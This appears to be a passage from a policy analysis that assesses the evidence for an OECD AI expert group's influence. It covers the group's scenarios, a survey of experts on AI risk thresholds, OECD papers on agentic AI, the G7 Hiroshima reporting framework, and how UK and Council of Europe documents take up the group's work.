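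The best evidence available is *documented use*, an official record that an organisation relied on the group's work for a particular task. *Follow-up* means that members of the group, or OECD staff who worked with them, developed one of its ideas further. It shows that the idea lasted, but not that anyone else adopted it. A *citation* shows only that an author knew of a document. *Similarity* is the weakest evidence, because two documents that draw on the same debate will resemble each other even if their authors had not read each other's work.

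### Use inside the OECD

The clearest documented use of the group's work was in the OECD's Global Strategy Group, where senior officials from member countries discuss long-term trends. Schönstein told the Expert Group in November 2024 that its scenarios had been "a key input" to a Global Strategy Group meeting on the futures of global AI governance, according to the OECD summary. The summary links to the record of the Expert Group's third meeting, in November 2023, so the officials apparently used material older than the 2024 report.

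The claim comes from one of the group's own co-chairs. The summary doesn't include what the officials concluded, and contributing to a discussion doesn't mean the group's work changed a decision.

The questions in the forecasting exercise with Hypermind also drew on the benefits and risks that the group's members had identified. According to the OECD, Rafał Kierzenkowski, its senior counsellor for strategic foresight, told members in June 2024 that the method was new to the organisation. The exercise was partly a test of whether such forecasts could inform AI governance. Members were due to receive invitations that July. The summaries of the next two meetings report no results and do not mention whether any forecasts reached policymakers.

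The group's effect on the 2030 trajectories paper is easier to trace. In March 2025 the co-chairs proposed scenarios for 2035, and members objected that AI might advance too quickly for that date to be useful on its own. According to the OECD, they asked for information about 2030, and the published paper covers the period to 2030. Members also supported starting with technical capabilities and leaving politics and economics for later, which is what Hobbs and colleagues did. The group therefore changed an OECD document, but the document does not commit any government to anything.

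### The survey on risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a set level of risk, capability or computing power above which extra duties apply to an AI system. Some members of the Expert Group asked for work on thresholds in June 2024. One suggested surveying a wider set of experts, especially in universities and civil society, because governments already consulted companies regularly. The co-chairs and the Secretariat then launched a public consultation on the group's OECD web pages, and an expert survey followed in September.

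*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both the survey and the consultation. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the OECD. The team invited 268 members of the OECD's expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it to take the survey, and 166 people took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Another 45 people answered the consultation's open questions.

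| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should pause development and deployment if a system crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should depend on the computing power used in training | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
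| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Computing power divided participants more than any other subject. Some regulators favor it as a measure because it is easy to count and outsiders can check it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold can become outdated. Participants mostly agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptably risky.

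Participants from companies tended to oppose using computing power even to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else tended to support it (0.79). This comparison may rest on very few people, perhaps 12 from companies and 33 others. The company averages that Schuett and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/12 and the others are all multiples of 1/33, as they would be with those numbers of respondents.

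Nobody has solved the problem of measuring AI risk. The United States aviation regulator can require that the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing stay below one in a billion per flight-hour, but advanced AI has no comparable record of past accidents, and one system can serve thousands of purposes. Survey participants agreed, on average, that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies might understate risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Their average score was zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a system's release.

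One way around this is to set thresholds for what a model can do, since developers can test capabilities more directly than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. But someone still has to judge how much risk a capability creates, and participants thought existing tests were too limited to make such thresholds easy to set (1.21).

When the Expert Group discussed the early results in November 2024, some members distinguished between how much risk a system poses, which is a matter for evidence, and how much risk a society should accept, which is a value judgement. Members also wanted a reason for using a threshold in each case. A speed limit makes sense because danger rises steeply above a certain speed, but some AI risks may have no such point.

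The survey cannot settle that last issue because it had no question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have suggested to participants that thresholds were desirable. Participation also fell from around 160 people on the first question to around 113 on the last.

The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute organised a discussion of AI risk thresholds at an event linked to the Paris summit in February 2025. Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries joined staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office, according to the OECD blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some participants doubted that older industries' methods could be applied to AI, while others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organisers still listed two open questions: how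 to measure each type of threshold, and what to do when a system crosses one.

The group's co-chairs and OECD staff did all this follow-up after governments had taken an interest. The session's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, refers to 27 countries' ambition to identify thresholds for frontier AI risks. Those countries had agreed on that ambition at the Seoul summit in May 2024, a month before the group's members asked for work on the subject.

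### AI agents, red lines and safety by design

GPAI's Tokyo centre had proposed three projects for 2025, but only the one on AI agents appears in the plan that the Expert Group discussed in March 2025. AI agents are systems that use tools and act towards a goal with some independence. Rossi's aims for the project were to take stock of existing definitions and to find evidence of how people were using agents.

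At the same meeting, Ashley Zlatinov of the AI company Anthropic showed its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model analysing legislation and drafting emails, as it might for congressional staff. Members worried that small errors would accumulate over a long task and asked whether users or developers should be liable for an agent's actions. One member doubted that "agentic AI" was a coherent category.

The OECD later published a paper on each of Rossi's aims. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, deals with definitions and distinguishes an AI agent from agentic AI, which generally means several agents coordinating on complex goals over long periods. It also describes four levels of autonomy, PPC Land reports. A system at the lowest level only makes recommendations. At the second level it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops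 it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use agents.

It is harder to know how much credit the Expert Group deserves. PPC Land names Russell and Rossi among the contributors to the February paper, but an OECD blog post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, credits a separate OECD.AI Expert Group on Agentic AI with developing it. More than 190 experts attended a workshop on the draft, and 16 national delegations contributed. The project is therefore a follow-up to the Expert Group's work, and the group was one of several contributors.

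It also delivered less than GPAI's centre had first proposed. The proposal included a framework for classifying agents by their characteristics, but the blog post leaves classifications designed for policymakers to future work.

The March 2025 plan includes neither red lines nor safety by design. GPAI's members were reviewing the proposals separately, so either project may have continued elsewhere. In November 2024 one member of the Expert Group had called the work on red lines timely, because the first provisions of the EU's AI Act would apply from February 2025, and wanted to study whether bans would also block useful applications. The threshold survey partly covered red lines, but it defined them by what a model can do, while the proposed project concerned limits in particular high-risk industries.

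The group planned to study AI capabilities first and then their effects on particular sectors, with sub-groups leading the work. Russell ended the March 2025 discussion of capability scenarios by announcing a member survey whose results would shape later workshops. The OECD summary gives no date for another full meeting.

### The G7's reporting framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework covers disclosure and risk management, two of the 2024 report's ten priorities. It grew out of a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, and the G7 asked the OECD for a way for organisations to report how they were carrying them out.

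Participating organisations describe their own practices in a standard questionnaire, and their answers are public. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) lists the questionnaire's seven themes, including identifying risks, information security, handling incidents and showing where AI-generated content came from. Organisations published 25 reports in 2025.

The OECD launched a revised version in May 2026. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice and see how each one does it. The OECD simplified the form, partly to attract smaller companies, and added direct questions about the risks of AI agents and the controls on them.

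Thirty-one organisations submitted reports between June and September 2026. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of them build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach.

The 2024 report advised governments to "require or promote" disclosure. The framework is voluntary, so it promotes disclosure without requiring it, and a company that wants to keep its practices private can decline to take part. The framework also covers how an organisation manages risk in general, whereas the 2024 report called for risk management throughout the life of high-risk systems.

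The published 2024 report cannot be the framework's origin, because it came out two months after the OECD presented the results of the framework's pilot to G7 members on 18 September. The OECD had tested a draft of the framework with 20 organisations between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework*. Members of the Expert Group had received a draft of the report by June, so some ideas may have passed between the two projects before publication, in either direction.

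The 2026 revision came late enough to reflect the group's work. Rossi had told members in March 2025 that nobody could yet assess the risks of agents at the level of the whole system, which is close to the gap that Russo and Choi found. But Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues attribute the revision to the spread of agents and a wish for simpler reporting and wider participation. By 2026 the OECD could see that companies were using agents without the Expert Group's help, so the resemblance doesn't show that the group influenced the revision. A G7 text that named the group's work as a reason for the change would be better evidence.

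### Governments and parliaments

In June 2026 the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated the scenarios that the office had prepared for the Bletchley summit. It cites the 2030 trajectories paper but not the 2024 report. The Expert Group reviewed the trajectories paper but did not write it, so *AI Scenarios 2030* cites the group's work only indirectly.

The British and OECD scenarios have a similar structure. The UK office sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and three of the OECD's four scenarios are divided in nearly the same way. Neither publication estimates probabilities. But the UK office kept its 2023 method, which combines several uncertainties, such as how secure AI systems are and how far countries cooperate. It also worked with the AI Security Institute, and the OECD had interviewed the institute's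 Jonas Sandbrink for its paper. Shared advisers could explain the resemblance, and some of the influence may have gone from Britain to the OECD.

They also differ on how slow progress could be. In the OECD's scenario for stalled progress, AI stays at roughly the capability scores of late 2024. The Government Office for Science has no equivalent scenario, and even its slowest ones assume AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026.

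The office wants departments to use its scenarios as a common starting point for long-term planning, so ideas from the OECD paper could reach British policy this way. It reports that departments have already tested policies against its 2023 scenarios, but this documents use of the office's own work rather than the OECD paper. The new publication also carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

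The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, regularly debates the OECD's work, so its documents give some indication of how visible the group is to parliamentarians. Delegations from OECD countries outside the Council also join these debates. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) was written for the next one. Its overview of the OECD's AI work covers the AI Principles, policy database, incident monitor, capability indicators and Hiroshima reporting framework, but does not mention the Expert Group or the 2024 report. The draft resolution that an Assembly committee adopted on 8 September 2026 does not mention them either.

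The committee's report is about the future of work, which partly explains the omission. But the overview includes tools that have little to do with employment, and Karamanli met the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, and other senior officials while preparing the report. They could have drawn attention to the group's work, so either they did not or Karamanli chose to leave it out.

The draft resolution recommends retraining for workers affected by AI, as the 2024 report did. The recommendation more likely came from the OECD's programme on AI and work than from the report. That programme began in 2020, and Karamanli credits it with extensive research on jobs and skills.
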